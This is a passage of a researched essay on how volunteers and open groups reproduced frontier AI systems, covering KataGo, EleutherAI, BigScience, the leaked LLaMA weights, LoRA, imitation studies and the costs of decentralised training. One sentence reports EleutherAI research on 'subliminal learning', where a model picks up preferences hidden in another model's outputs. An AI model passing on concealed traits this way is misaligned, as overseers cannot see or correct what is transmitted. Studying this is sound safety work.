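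To find out which improvements had helped, Wu did shorter training runs of about two days, each with one improvement removed. He measured how much more training each run needed to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | What it does | Extra training needed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search effort | Searches some moves thoroughly and most moves quickly, so that more games finish | 1.37 times |
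| Forced exploration | Makes the search try unusual moves, then removes most of the failed attempts from the training data | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | Lets each part of the network use information from the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much the winner will lead | 1.65 times |
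| Go-specific knowledge | Supplies facts about the position, such as which stones a common capturing tactic can take | 1.55 times |

To explain why predicting territory has such a large effect, Wu gives the example of a player who loses a game by misjudging one corner. A network trained only on the result gets no direct information about which part of the board caused the loss. If it also predicts who will own each point, its errors are concentrated in that corner.

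The six factors multiply to a saving of about 9 times, well short of 50. Wu thinks 9 is too low because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering, but lacked the resources to rebuild DeepMind's or Facebook's systems to check.

KataGo is only partly a volunteer success. Wu worked for Jane Street, a trading firm, and trained the first version on its computers, using 28 GPUs for 19 days. Few hobbyists could have borrowed that much hardware, although a large company would have considered this a small experiment. Volunteers took over generating the training games in a public run that began in November 2020. By April 2024, 1,092 people had contributed 59.7 million games, according to KataGo's training site. Only 43 were active in the latest week, but they added about 132,000 games, so a few dozen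 dedicated people can keep a project going when its network is this easy to share.

KataGo also shows that testing by self-play can miss weaknesses. In Wu's main run, a new network replaced the current one only if it won at least half of 200 games against it. The networks became superhuman under this rule, but they mostly faced opponents that played like themselves. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that beat KataGo after being trained specifically to find its weaknesses. By then, KataGo's newest networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, about 30 times as many as the first version. The researchers chose KataGo because it was the strongest publicly available Go program, so its openness helped outsiders find the weaknesses.

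### Conditions for success

Volunteers succeeded here with an unusual kind of problem. DeepMind had published the method and shown that it worked, which removed the risk that years of donated computing would produce nothing. Chess and Go have an exact score, so developers could tell whether a new network was better without asking an expert, and supporters could watch the program improve. OpenCog could show its donors neither a proven method nor measurable progress. The part of the work that needed the most computing also consisted of independent games, which volunteers could run on separate machines.

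The volunteers also had time. DeepMind did not keep entering stronger versions of AlphaZero in competitions, so a project that was 18 months behind could catch up by continuing to work. If the laboratory had kept improving its program, the same project might have stayed 18 months behind indefinitely.

Stockfish kept improving. Version 19 came out in September 2026, and in November a widely used rating list ranked it as the strongest program running on ordinary processors, at about 3,650 Elo. KataGo is still being developed, and a new version came out in August. Leela had played more than 2.5 billion training games by June 2025, over 50 times as many as AlphaZero, but in 2026 it finished third in TCEC's top division and missed the final.

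## Rebuilding GPT-3: EleutherAI and BigScience

Rebuilding a language model was harder for volunteers than rebuilding AlphaZero, because they could not easily divide pretraining among themselves and OpenAI kept improving its models. Two open groups, EleutherAI and BigScience, set out to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020 and offered only through its own service. EleutherAI began as a chat group of hobbyists. BigScience was a research workshop with more than 1,000 participants and time on a French public supercomputer.

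### What they had to match

OpenAI described its model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The full GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, almost all of them weights, and learned from 300 billion tokens. These two numbers are enough to estimate the training compute. To predict one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, so the total is six operations per parameter per token:

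6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP

OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and published test scores and the main training settings for every size. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training data, but imitators could use the published settings and try to match the smaller models before attempting the full one.

### The Pile, GPT-Neo and GPT-J

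Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 on Discord, a chat service. Leahy already had access to Google's TPUs through a programme that lends them to researchers. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI says that its members did not expect to get far but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic.

EleutherAI needed training data first, because OpenAI had revealed few details of its own. A team of ten, according to VentureBeat, curated the Pile, 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including research papers, books, Wikipedia and computer code. EleutherAI published it on 1 January 2021. Newcomers could help with the data without much preparation. Laurence Golding, a web developer, found the group through a Reddit post and spent the next month collecting and processing text.

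The next day EleutherAI announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, which would lend it the GPUs for a model of GPT-3's size free of charge. In return, EleutherAI would publicly thank the company, try to distil the model into one that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights.

Meanwhile, the group used Google's TPUs to train two models called GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Members considered them practice and left them on their hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. Some of the delay in matching OpenAI's smaller models therefore happened because nobody had thought outsiders would want GPT-Neo, not because the group lacked resources.

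GPT-J followed in June 2021, with 6 billion parameters and 402 billion tokens of training data (Wang and Komatsuzaki, 2021, *GPT-J-6B*). According to InfoQ (2021), training took about five weeks on Google's TPUs and produced a model about as accurate as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. By the formula above, training used about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI had used for its version.

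Import AI's *The scaling will continue until performance saturates* (2021) called it mysterious that Google was supplying computing for these replications without really acknowledging it. EleutherAI had explained publicly why it was releasing the models, but Google had not explained its part in them.

### The GPT-NeoX-20B run

By mid-2021 EleutherAI had new training software, GPT-NeoX, that could handle a model with 175 billion parameters. But the group lacked the hardware because a global chip shortage had delayed CoreWeave's cluster. When people asked for a date, Leahy told them that "we all do this in our spare time and have dayjobs".

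The cluster that eventually arrived had 96 Nvidia A100 chips. Members spent two weeks getting its unfamiliar network working, then started training a model with 20 billion parameters. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*) could not practically test different settings at that size, so they estimated a learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) from those OpenAI had published for its 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models. Anyone could watch the work on Discord, but far fewer people could do the hardest parts. The paper has 17 authors and credits only five with building the training infrastructure.

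The volunteers rushed even though they had no investors to satisfy. EleutherAI recalls in a later history that members were so eager to start that they forgot to plan enough storage for the saved copies of the model. They decided to move files by hand whenever the disk filled up, but they forgot more than once, and the run crashed each time. A coding mistake also gave each layer of the network two separate normalisation steps (which keep its numbers in a manageable range) instead of a shared one, as designed. By the time anyone noticed, it was too late to start again, but small experiments later suggested that the mistake had done no harm.

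OpenAI had made a comparable choice with GPT-3. A bug left some test material in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Paid and unpaid teams both have a strong reason to leave a mistake uncorrected if they find it late in pretraining.

EleutherAI had planned to release its model at the end of 2021, but the model was still improving when it reached the end of the Pile. The team began a second pass through the data and stopped in late January, after 1,830 hours of training. It then publicly promised the weights and a paper for 9 February, which left a week for most of the testing and writing. Its announcement understated the model's abilities because a bug in the code that merged the weight files had degraded the tested copy. The paper's main text also gives a learning rate ten times too low, an error readers could catch because the team printed its configuration, with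 the correct rate, in the appendix.

### How the models scored

Black and colleagues tested GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B and four GPT-3 models with the same software. OpenAI had not confirmed the sizes of the models it sold, so the table gives estimates for Babbage, Curie and DaVinci. The GPT-Neo scores come from PromptLayer, a software company, and may be less comparable. LAMBADA tests prediction of a passage's last word, PIQA tests common sense about physical tasks, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge. The prompts contained no worked examples.

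| Model | Date | Parameters | Computing from | LAMBADA | PIQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | Google | 62.2% | 72.1% | – |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | Google | 68.3% | 75.2% | 17.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave | 72.0% | 77.9% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 2020 | 1.3 billion | Microsoft | 62.5% | 74.5% | 11.5% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 2020 | 6.7 billion | Microsoft | 69.3% | 76.7% | 19.6% |
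| GPT-3 DaVinci | 2020 | 175 billion | Microsoft | 75.2% | 79.1% | 40.9% |

The larger GPT-Neo did no better than a GPT-3 model half its size. GPT-J came close to Curie, and GPT-NeoX-20B beat Curie on all three tests but trailed DaVinci. That gap was small on PIQA and large on TriviaQA, probably because a bigger model can store more facts.

EleutherAI's models were better at arithmetic than GPT-3 models of similar size. Black and colleagues suspected that the equations in the Pile had helped, but warned against assuming that the models had learned to reason about numbers. Other researchers had found that GPT-J did better on sums that appeared more often in the Pile. They could check this because the Pile was public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-3.

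A small change in how a test is scored can affect results as much as the choice of model. On one multiple-choice exam, testers normally compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A to D. When EleutherAI compared the probabilities of the full answers instead, scores rose by about as much as they do from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to one with 175 billion. A claim that an open model "matched GPT-3" therefore holds only if both models were given the same test and scored in the same way.

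### Why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion

Training GPT-3 took about six times as much compute as training GPT-NeoX-20B. GPT-NeoX-20B had taken 76 days to train on 96 chips, so a model the size of GPT-3 would have taken about 15 months on the same chips, even without breakdowns. CoreWeave had agreed to supply enough hardware for a model that size, but the shortage made that promise hard to keep.

The group was also losing people. Leahy and Black left to found Conjecture, an AI safety company, while Gao and Ben Wang, who had built GPT-J, joined OpenAI. Stability AI, an image-generation company, hired most of the members who had worked on making pictures from text. The volunteers had learned skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and EleutherAI was asking them to work for free. Leahy had also found that unpaid people are reluctant to do boring work. Each departure made the Discord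 server less interesting, which encouraged others to leave, and by the middle of 2022 the remaining members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over.

By then a bigger model from EleutherAI would also have been less useful. EleutherAI had wanted researchers to be able to study something like GPT-3 directly. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth. The largest was the size of GPT-3, so researchers no longer needed EleutherAI to train one.

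### Staying behind the frontier

EleutherAI did not want to be first, because its members worried about the dangers of advanced AI. Leahy has said that while he led the group, it would not release anything that pushed the frontier, and that it delayed or withheld some discoveries for this reason.

Black and colleagues thought GPT-NeoX-20B was safe to release because the organisations pursuing more powerful AI most aggressively already had better models and would gain little from it. They argued that OpenAI had already revealed the most valuable lesson of GPT-3, which was that making language models much larger works. But safety researchers outside the big companies could not examine a model's weights unless someone published them. Black and colleagues also argued that companies and governments were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with such models.

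This argument holds only for a developer that is behind. Black and colleagues acknowledged this when they wrote that their case depended on the circumstances of this particular release. The policy probably did little to slow EleutherAI, since the group never had enough hardware to overtake OpenAI. But it means that some of the gap was deliberate, and that EleutherAI's record is weak evidence of what volunteers could do if they were trying to win.

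### Pythia and a paid staff

Stella Biderman, a lead author on the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, spent the summer of 2022 planning how to revive EleutherAI. The group had long described its openness as more than publishing results. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) wrote in *EleutherAI* that anyone could observe and contribute at every stage of its research. People had joined the server to be near that research, so Biderman persuaded members to run projects there again and helped core contributors find money to work part-time.

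Her own project became Pythia, a set of models released on 16 December 2022, ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. EleutherAI published copies of each model saved throughout its training, along with the order in which it saw the data. Researchers can use these to find out, for example, when a model memorised a passage, how many times it had seen the passage by then, and whether a larger model memorised it sooner. None of this requires a model as strong as GPT-3, so Pythia suited a group with limited computing power.

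In early 2023 EleutherAI changed from a volunteer project into a nonprofit research institute with salaried staff, largely because it had not been able to keep its most experienced people as volunteers. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported that 20 scientists could now work for it full-time.

In November 2026 EleutherAI listed 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. In June 2025 it released the Common Pile, which EleutherAI's *Research Notes* describe as eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or in the public domain. That summer it launched a mentored research programme, which ran again in 2026. It is also trying to build open-weight models whose safeguards survive retraining.

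EleutherAI's recent work includes experiments on "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up a preference that those outputs don't obviously express. Its researchers found that this can happen even between models with different designs, sizes and training data. EleutherAI also maintains its GPT-NeoX software, which US national laboratories use, according to Tan and colleagues. Other nonprofit and academic teams now build the strongest fully open models.

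### BigScience's working groups

BigScience got its computing power from the French government. The project grew out of talks in early 2021 between the company Hugging Face and the French organisations behind Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. The national research centre, CNRS, and the national supercomputing agency granted the project computing time worth about €3 million.

BigScience did not pay most of its participants, but it was less of a hobby than EleutherAI. Many were academics or company researchers whose employers let them take part, and Hugging Face's staff did much of the coordination and engineering. Biderman and others from EleutherAI also joined.

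About 30 working groups divided up the decisions. Each had chairs and dealt with one subject, such as data sources, model design, testing or the licence, and people could belong to several groups. Organisers chose the first languages from the world's most widely spoken, taking some for which they could find fluent volunteers. Any three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose its sources and oversee how the project processed the text.

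The design group instead trained small models to compare designs, then worked out how large a model the project could train with about a million GPU-hours. The resulting model, BLOOM, has 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Training began on 11 March 2022, and BigScience released the weights on 12 July. The final run used about 1.08 million GPU-hours, six times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B.

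BLOOM learned from text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and only about 30% of it was English. It trained on 366 billion tokens, so it saw roughly 110 billion tokens of English, while GPT-3 saw 300 billion tokens that were overwhelmingly English. This put BLOOM at a large disadvantage on English tests, although text in one language can help a model somewhat with another. In return, speakers of languages such as Arabic and Spanish got one of the first very large models designed to handle their language.

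The main drawback of documentation was the time it took. The data groups spent months finding sources, recording where they came from and discussing the rights of the people who had written them. A small team could have downloaded a general collection of web pages and started sooner. No one can reliably tell how much stronger BLOOM would have been if the data groups had worked on training instead, because many of their members had joined specifically to improve how developers handle data.

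### Meta's OPT-175B

Meta trained a model of the same size, OPT-175B, a few months earlier. Its paid researchers had about 1,000 A100 chips and wanted to finish by the end of 2021, about three months after they started. They completed the run in early January 2022. In May Meta released the model to researchers who applied for access, together with the logbook described earlier.

The logbook shows a team working in a hurry. Early attempts kept becoming unstable, so the team abandoned them and started again with settings closer to those that OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia had published. During the two-month main run, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. When the model's errors suddenly increased, engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They also changed the training algorithm partway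 through, then changed it back when that didn't help.

BLOOM's run went much more smoothly. BigScience reported one or two GPU failures a week, with spare machines taking over automatically, and a single sudden rise in errors, from which the model quickly recovered. A software bug and full disks caused some stoppages of five to ten hours. An important reason for the smoother run was that the team had already tried to train a 104-billion-parameter model, seen it become unstable, and switched to a number format that handles very large values better.

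This comparison supports the common view that open projects are slower and more careful. BigScience spent about ten months preparing, and Meta's team had finished its model before BLOOM's training began. But BLOOM's training also ran smoothly partly because of the hardware. Meta used more than twice as many chips, so more parts could fail, and the two clusters may not have been equally reliable. EleutherAI's crashes also show that volunteers do not automatically take more care. BigScience had a good reason to practise first, because it had a fixed grant of computer time and only one chance to use it.

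### The lag to GPT-3

OpenAI described all eight sizes of GPT-3 on the same day, so each open model can be compared with the GPT-3 version closest in size and the one closest in test scores.

| Open model | Months after GPT-3 | Nearest version by size | Nearest version by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 10 | 2.7 billion | 1.3 billion |
| GPT-J | 12 | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 | 13 billion | Between 6.7 billion and 175 billion |
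| OPT-175B | 23 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| BLOOM | 25 | 175 billion | Roughly 175 billion in English |

EleutherAI never caught up with the full GPT-3 by either measure. Meta took 23 months to do so, and BigScience took 25. The scores for these two are approximate. In broad tests that Stanford University published in late 2022, BigScience's BLOOM was roughly level with the original GPT-3 in English and somewhat behind Meta's OPT-175B. BigScience, a volunteer-supported project, finished about two months after Meta, one of the world's richest companies, although Meta had started much later and restricted who could download its largest model.

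Size was also a poor target. In March 2022, less than three weeks after BLOOM's training began, DeepMind published evidence that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a given amount of compute. GPT-3 had used fewer than 2, and BLOOM would use about 2. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute is 6 × *N* × 20*N*, or 120*N*², where *N* is the number of parameters. BLOOM's 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP could therefore have trained a model with about 57 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. BigScience and Meta had reproduced GPT-3's main inefficiency by copying its proportions. EleutherAI had reached about 20 tokens per parameter by accident when it let GPT-NeoX-20B keep training.

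OpenAI kept developing new models while EleutherAI and BigScience worked to reproduce GPT-3. In 2021 it released Codex, a model for writing computer code, and in January 2022, just before GPT-NeoX-20B appeared, it introduced versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the next model, GPT-3.5, as capable of fluent conversation and the basis for the original ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, a month after BigScience released BLOOM.

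## The leaked LLaMA weights and the cheap chatbots of 2023

EleutherAI and BigScience had to pretrain their own models. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a strong base model from Meta, which let outsiders skip pretraining. Within a month, small teams had built chatbots on it for a few hundred dollars each, and a Google engineer was warning colleagues that open developers would overtake the company.

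### LLaMA and the leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models, on 24 February 2023. DeepMind's figure of about 20 training tokens per parameter had not accounted for the compute needed to run the model after training. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) wanted models that needed little compute to run, so in *LLaMA* they trained small ones for much longer. The smallest, with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on a trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter.

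The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the largest version scored 63.4%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 33.6% for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B.

Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used 2,048 A100 chips for about five months. That is roughly 7.5 million GPU-hours, seven times as many as BLOOM's final run used. The final runs of the four LLaMA models account for only about a quarter of that total, so most of the computing presumably went into experiments and earlier attempts.

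CyberScoop reported that Meta gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

### llama.cpp, Alpaca and Vicuna

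A week later, on 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. It uses quantization, which means storing each weight less precisely. The smallest LLaMA takes up about 13 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight. Gerganov's program rounded the weights to 4 bits, and Willison (2023), in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, found that this reduced the model to 4 GB. Gerganov had written the program in an evening, and he warned users in his notes that he had no idea whether it worked correctly. It did work, though people expect open projects to be slower and more careful than this.

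Stanford University's *Alpaca* followed on 13 March (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The team started with 175 requests and answers written by people, had one of OpenAI's models produce 52,000 similar ones, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on them. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. Alpaca gave the wrong capital for Tanzania. The team later took down its public demonstration because of hosting costs and weak content filters.

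Vicuna, the chatbot trained on shared ChatGPT conversations, came out on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at about $300.

| | Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
| Stated cost | Under $500 for data and under $100 for training | About $300 for training |
| Fine-tuning | 24 GPU-hours | About 190 GPU-hours |
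| Meta's pretraining of the base model | 82,432 GPU-hours | 135,168 GPU-hours |

Neither team could turn its chatbot into a product. Meta's licence ruled out commercial use, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' answers to develop competitors.

### The "no moat" memo

In early April, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a memo inside the company. A consulting firm, SemiAnalysis, published it on 4 May, and Fortune (2023) named Sernau as its author. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. Sernau's title was "We Have No Moat", and he added that OpenAI had none either. The text appears in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. His argument ran as follows:

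1. Fine-tuning had become so cheap that almost anyone with an idea could try it. An update to a popular model cost about $100 and usually took less than a day.
2. The updates could be stacked. One person might teach a model to follow instructions, and others could then add dialogue, reasoning or the use of tools.
3. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch throws away the improvements people have made to the old one, and has to wait much longer to try each new idea.
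4. Small models that improve quickly will therefore overtake large models that start ahead.

Sernau acknowledged that Google's models were still slightly better, but thought the gap was closing very fast. He expected customers to refuse to pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good, and he wanted Google to publish the weights of some small models. He also called Meta the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving its design for free. Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, said they disagreed with it.

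### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

The $100 updates used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, had developed at Microsoft. A model's weights are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix *W*₀. LoRA leaves *W*₀ alone and learns a change to it, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner matrices:

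*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The rank *r* is small. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*₀, but training adjusts only *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers instead of *dk*. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves as before until training begins.

In the smallest LLaMA, many of the matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 for matrices of this size, which gives:

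- ordinary fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers
- LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers

That is 256 times fewer. In their main example, Hu and colleagues adapted two matrices in each layer and left everything else fixed. Doing the same across this model's 32 layers means training 64 × 65,536 numbers, or about 4.2 million, which is 0.06% of the model's 6.7 billion. The finished update takes up about 8 MB, so people can share it as easily as a few photographs.

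LoRA saves much more memory than time. Ordinary fine-tuning stores extra running totals for every weight it might change, while LoRA stores them only for the small matrices. For GPT-3, this cut the memory needed from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Training took only about a quarter less time, because the computer still had to run the whole model on every example. Hobbyists benefited mainly because they could use hardware they already owned. Sernau pointed to a version of Alpaca that the programmer Eric Wang had trained within hours on one consumer graphics card.

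Sernau was right that the updates can add up. The sum of two rank-8 changes can have a rank of 16, so a long series of them could alter a model more than any single one. That makes a large improvement possible, but it doesn't guarantee that hobbyists will find one. An update fits only the weights it was trained on, so when a better base model comes out, people have to train their updates again. Sernau's point about lost improvements therefore applied to volunteers as well as to Google.

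### Open Assistant

Most of the cheap chatbots learned from answers written by OpenAI's models. Open Assistant, which began in January 2023, asked volunteers to write the answers instead. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 13,500 contributors. The dataset contained 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Machines wrote about 5% of the messages.

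The project's website divided the work into small tasks, each useful even if the volunteer never came back. A volunteer could write an opening request, answer one as the assistant, continue the conversation as the user, label a message, or rank several answers to the same request.

Other volunteers did most of the checking. Several of them reviewed each opening request before anyone could build on it, and the site automatically removed messages that more than one person had marked as spam. Contributors earned points when others ranked their answers highly and could lose points for bad answers. Moderators had a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most complaints and negative ratings. In later automatic tests, the deleted messages scored as more toxic on average than the ones that stayed.

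So many volunteers wanted to write opening requests, rather than do other tasks, that the site had to choose among them by lottery. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got past the first message, and only 10,968 were complete. A few people did much of the work. In a survey of contributors, 89% were male and the median age was 26, so the data probably reflects a narrow range of interests.

The team used the data to fine-tune models from Meta, EleutherAI and others on donated computers. According to Sernau's memo, people preferred an early version to ChatGPT 48.3% of the time. But in a programming test, ChatGPT solved 72% of the problems and the best Open Assistant model solved 20%. One model got a higher chat rating than ChatGPT but solved only 9% of the programming problems.

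OpenAssistant closed in October 2023. Its founder, Yannic Kilcher, said that running and moderating the website had become too much work to justify (Willison, 2023, *OpenAssistant is Completed*). Other teams had already trained models on the project's dataset, so the dataset's value did not depend on the chatbot's success.

### Testing the imitations

Alpaca and Vicuna were trained by distillation, in which a weaker model learns to predict a stronger model's answers token by token. A developer that owns the stronger model can also train the weaker one on the probabilities the stronger model gave to every possible next token, which show where different tokens were almost equally likely. Outsiders usually see only the finished text, so they get less information from each answer.

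In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much ability a model gains by imitating a proprietary one. They had good reason to expect success, because the whole team behind Koala, one of the chatbots that had impressed Sernau, helped write the paper. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using between 300,000 and 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which.

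The raters judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The researchers then gave the models tests with definite answers, and the apparent equality disappeared. Training on ChatGPT conversations did not improve scores in general knowledge or programming, and on a set of factual questions it made them worse:

| Training on ChatGPT's answers | LLaMA, 7 billion | LLaMA, 13 billion |
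|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad mixture of conversations | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT itself scored 31%. Distillation could therefore teach one narrow skill quite well, but training on a general collection of conversations did not make the model more capable overall. A larger base model did raise scores.

The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, an imitation model's explanation of a machine-learning method had the same layout as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

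A model can quickly learn a habit such as writing lists from ChatGPT's answers because a large share of them contain lists, but any particular fact appears in very few. Even the largest imitation dataset was less than a six-thousandth of the size of LLaMA's pretraining data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that most of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, and warned that training a model to imitate answers beyond its own knowledge may teach it to guess.

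This is strong evidence against Sernau's statement that the best small models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". It is weaker evidence against his prediction, because the researchers tried larger amounts of the same kind of data, while he expected many people to add different improvements over time.

Vicuna's rating had misled people in a similar way. LMSYS, the group behind it, announced that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had scored both chatbots' answers to 80 questions, with a maximum of 10 points per answer, and gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, but this scale makes most models look similar. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 gave LLaMA without fine-tuning 513 points, or 74% of ChatGPT's total, although that model often failed to follow instructions.

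GPT-4 also rated ChatGPT's answer higher than Vicuna's on 55% of the questions. LMSYS had noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code, where mistakes matter most. Gudibande and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of their own models followed the same trends as human ratings, so style could probably influence an automatic judge too.

### Copies of Deep Research and DeepSeek-R1

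Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work better with a stronger base model, which would already have the knowledge and need only to learn how to use it. Results from early 2025 support this. DeepSeek trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the output of its reasoning model, R1, and they became much better at reasoning. *We Have No Moat* (Zemlin, 2025) describes a Stanford experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an open model on 1,000 worked examples and had it reason for longer before answering. The training took 26 minutes and cost $30, and the model nearly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics problems.

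The examples included the reasoning as well as the answer, so the model could copy the method. The test also covered only one kind of task, and imitation had already worked on that kind in 2023. Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, acknowledges that the base model cost far more than $30. Distillation is now valuable enough that American companies have accused Chinese competitors of doing it without permission.

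Zemlin's main example of speed is Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. Hugging Face released an open version a day after OpenAI's launch, and Zemlin thought it was close to the original but not yet on par with it. Five other open versions were available. He concluded that closed developers' lead had shrunk to 24 hours.

That figure applies to the software that controls when a language model searches and what it does with the results, which developers can write around an existing model. Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce R1, was a larger job. DeepSeek had published R1's weights without the training data or code, and Hugging Face set out to rebuild both. Hugging Face had made progress but had not finished when Zemlin wrote in February 2025. It is a company with paid engineers, so neither project shows how fast volunteers can work.

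### What volunteers sped up

Volunteers made the biggest difference in getting models to run on ordinary computers, and Willison later wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's influence there. Volunteers also collected conversations and made and shared cheap fine-tuned versions. But universities built Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, and Microsoft had invented LoRA. OpenAI's models generated most of the answers that the cheap chatbots were trained on.

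Fine-tuning Alpaca took 0.03% as much GPU time as Meta had used to pretrain its base model, LLaMA. Outsiders did the fine-tuning in days, and by Sernau's account they were faster at it than Google, but they could not start until Meta's weights were available.

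## Training large models on pooled computers

The people who fine-tuned LLaMA depended on Meta to pretrain it. But together, the world's computer owners have far more chips than any one laboratory. By late 2026, companies had pretrained several models by pooling some of these chips over the internet. The largest used about a thousandth of the compute that went into leading models of 2025.

### Folding@home and the cost of staying in step

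Folding@home is a volunteer computing network that simulates how proteins move, which helps researchers look for drugs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes it as the largest collaborative computing project to date. At its peak, the network performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. A hundred days at that rate would total about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training compute of GPT-4.

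Computers can work separately on pieces of a protein simulation or on the self-play games of chess and Go programs. In pretraining, however, the machines have to combine their adjustments after each batch of text before they start the next, or their copies of the model will drift apart.

For a model with 10 billion weights, one set of adjustments at 32 bits per weight takes up 40 GB, or 320 gigabits. Training on a trillion tokens in batches of 8.4 million requires about 120,000 such updates. The time to send them depends on the connection:

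| Connection | Speed | One update | 120,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits per second | 89 minutes | 20 years |
| Fast internet line | 1 gigabit per second | 5.3 minutes | 1.2 years |
| Data-centre link | 3.2 terabits per second | 0.1 seconds | 3.3 hours |

A real exchange takes roughly twice as long, because each machine has to receive the combined result as well as send its own part. These exchanges add little to weeks of computing in a data centre, but they make the run impossible over a home internet connection.

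Home computers are also unreliable, and ordinary training software assumes a fixed set of machines. If one disappears during an exchange, the others wait for it and then the whole job stops. Even companies that own their hardware have this problem. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while Meta was training its largest Llama 3 model.

### How DiLoCo works

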